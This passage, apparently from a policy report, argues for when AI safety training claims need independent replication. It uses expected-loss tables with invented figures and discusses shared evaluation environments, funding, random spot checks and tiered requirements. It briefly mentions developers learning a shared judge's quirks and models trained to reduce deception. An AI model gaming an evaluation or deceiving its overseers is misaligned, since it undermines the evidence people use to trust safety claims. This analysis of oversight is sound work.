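Running a second environment can take little compute if the models are small. Each method in Chen and colleagues' main study took about 30 minutes of training on a single data-centre chip, and Wen and colleagues could fine-tune their 4-billion-parameter student in under two hours. Working out what the original team did may take more work than the training. The outsiders who repeated Anthropic's Model Spec Midtraining had to reconstruct the training code and some of the data.

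Methods that start in pretraining are much more expensive. The Cambridge group trained each of its models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, roughly 1,600 times as many as OpenAI used in the document stage of its own test. Repeating the full experiment would require at least two such models, and several more to measure how much the results vary by chance. To test a method on a leading company's largest model, outsiders would also need the company's private training system. Wen and colleagues could try one of their methods on Claude Sonnet 4 only because they had access to Anthropic's training system.

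A sensible compromise is to test the developer's own models in the new environment and repeat the training on a smaller open model. If the gain appears only in the developer's models, the developer has made those models safer but hasn't yet shown that the method will help others.

### When the test is worth the money

Whether to require a replication depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let p be the probability that an intervention works, given the developer's own results. Let s be the chance that a working intervention passes the second test, and f the chance that a useless one passes. If C is the cost of the test, B the loss from rejecting a useful intervention and H the loss from relying on a useless one, then a rule of relying only on interventions that pass has an expected loss of

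C + p(1 − s)B + (1 − p)fH.

Relying on every intervention without testing it has an expected loss of (1 − p)H, and rejecting every intervention has an expected loss of pB.

Suppose, using invented figures, that p is 0.7, each test costs $100,000 including some delay, and rejecting useful training would lose $1 million. A good test passes 80% of working interventions and 20% of useless ones, as in the earlier hospital example, while a poor test passes 55% and 45%. When the rule requires two good tests, their errors are independent, and the laboratory pays for the second only if the intervention passes the first.

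| Rule | Expected loss if a useless intervention costs $3 million | Expected loss if it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on it without a test | $900,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Reject it without a test | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Require one good test | $420,000 | $840,000 |
| Require two good tests | $450,000 | $534,000 |
| Require one poor test | $820,000 | $1,765,000 |

At the lower stakes, one good test is best, and a second costs slightly more than it saves. At the higher stakes, relying on a single pass is worse than rejecting the intervention, but requiring two passes is better than either. The poor test wastes money in both columns. A rule that required a second environment regardless of its quality could therefore leave everyone worse off than rejecting the claim.

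When little depends on a claim, even a good test of it may not be worth buying. If relying on the training would lose only $200,000 should it prove useless, the expected loss from using it untested is $60,000, which is less than the price of the test.

Developers may not commission these tests voluntarily, because others would bear much of the harm from useless training. In the same calculation, suppose that useless training would cause $3 million of harm, with customers and the public bearing nine-tenths of it. The company's own expected loss is then $90,000 if it skips the test and $258,000 if it runs one good test. The second figure is higher because the company pays for the test and also loses whenever the test wrongly rejects useful training. Skipping the test is cheaper for the company, even though it more than doubles the total expected loss. This is a reason for someone else to require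 the test or pay for it.

The weakest part of the argument is the value of p. A developer will say that its internal evidence is excellent, and if p were 0.99, a test would not be worth $100,000 in either column. Nobody can estimate p properly until researchers have replicated a representative sample of past claims.

### Small laboratories

A fixed price of $90,000 is trivial for a company that trains the largest models, but it might use up a university group's entire project budget. If journals or regulators counted only replicated gains, only large companies could get their methods certified, even when small groups had better ideas. Rich companies could also afford to enter many interventions and announce only the ones that passed.

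This objection is strong against a rule that makes each developer buy its own replication, but weaker if small groups can use an environment somebody else has built. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a programme in July 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), developers can submit a model and find out how it performs on data kept out of every model's training set, without organising their own evaluation. The programme started with three tasks and will publish its results.

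NIST measures how well models perform, not whether an intervention made them safer. A shared programme for testing interventions would therefore have to accept models in pairs, M₀ and M₁, and include the controls described earlier. If the whole field depended on one environment, though, every developer would have a reason to learn its quirks, and a single fault in its judge would affect every result. Three or four shared environments, with some scenarios replaced each year, would reduce both risks.

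Replication environments still need funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as convener, because charitable funding is unpredictable and too small. An evaluator paid from this fund wouldn't depend on the particular company it was testing, but it might still depend on the industry as a whole, so the companies should have no say in which evaluators receive the money.

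Random spot checks would also reduce the cost. If a field produced 500 claims of safety gains a year, replicating all of them at $90,000 each would cost $45 million, while replicating 50 chosen at random would cost $4.5 million. Knowing that their claim had a one in ten chance of being checked would give researchers some reason to be careful, if failures were made public. They would have to keep M₀ and M₁ available so that their claim could be checked, which costs very little.

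Spot checks would also give an unbiased estimate of how often safety claims fail, which re-tests of hand-picked targets cannot. With 50 replications, its margin of error would be at most 14 percentage points. That is rather wide, but it would give future readers a much better basis for choosing p.

### Matching the requirement to the stakes

Other industries already ask for more evidence when failure would do more harm. Tlaie and Farrell note that European law requires outside assessment of high-risk medical devices, and they recommend that outside evaluation of AI start with the most advanced models and high-stakes uses. They acknowledge there may not yet be enough evaluators, but think waiting would let poor practices become the norm.

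The French national institute for AI evaluation, as summarised by UK AISI, advises evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise to first work out which decision the evaluation is meant to inform. If the office team would release the same model whether the hospital test succeeded or failed, the money would have been better spent on another laboratory's work.

Navaie wants evidence to become stricter as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. The example is aviation, where engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. By the formula for clean trials, demonstrating that rate by flying alone would take nearly 3 billion hours without a crash, so manufacturers have to rely heavily on analysing the design. Navaie doesn't propose a similar number for AI, because nobody has the necessary failure data.

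A tiered requirement might look like this:

| How people will use the claim | What the developer would need |
|---|---|
| As an idea for other researchers | Enough detail to repeat the work, with both models available for a spot check |
| As advice to other developers to adopt the method | A pass in a shared environment, and a repeat of the training on at least one other model |
| As a reason to release a product | A registered test in a good environment that the developer did not build |
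| As a reason to remove another protection against severe harm | Passes in at least two independent environments, a hostile red-team exercise and continued monitoring |

The tiers depend on how people will use a claim because a developer could too easily understate the harm a mistake would do. The developer would find it harder to hide that it had released a product or stopped using a filter. The same research can also move up a tier when its use changes. A student's method for reducing deception needs no outside replication when it appears as an idea tested on a small model, but a company that later cites the paper as a reason to drop its human reviewers should have to pay for the tests in the last row.
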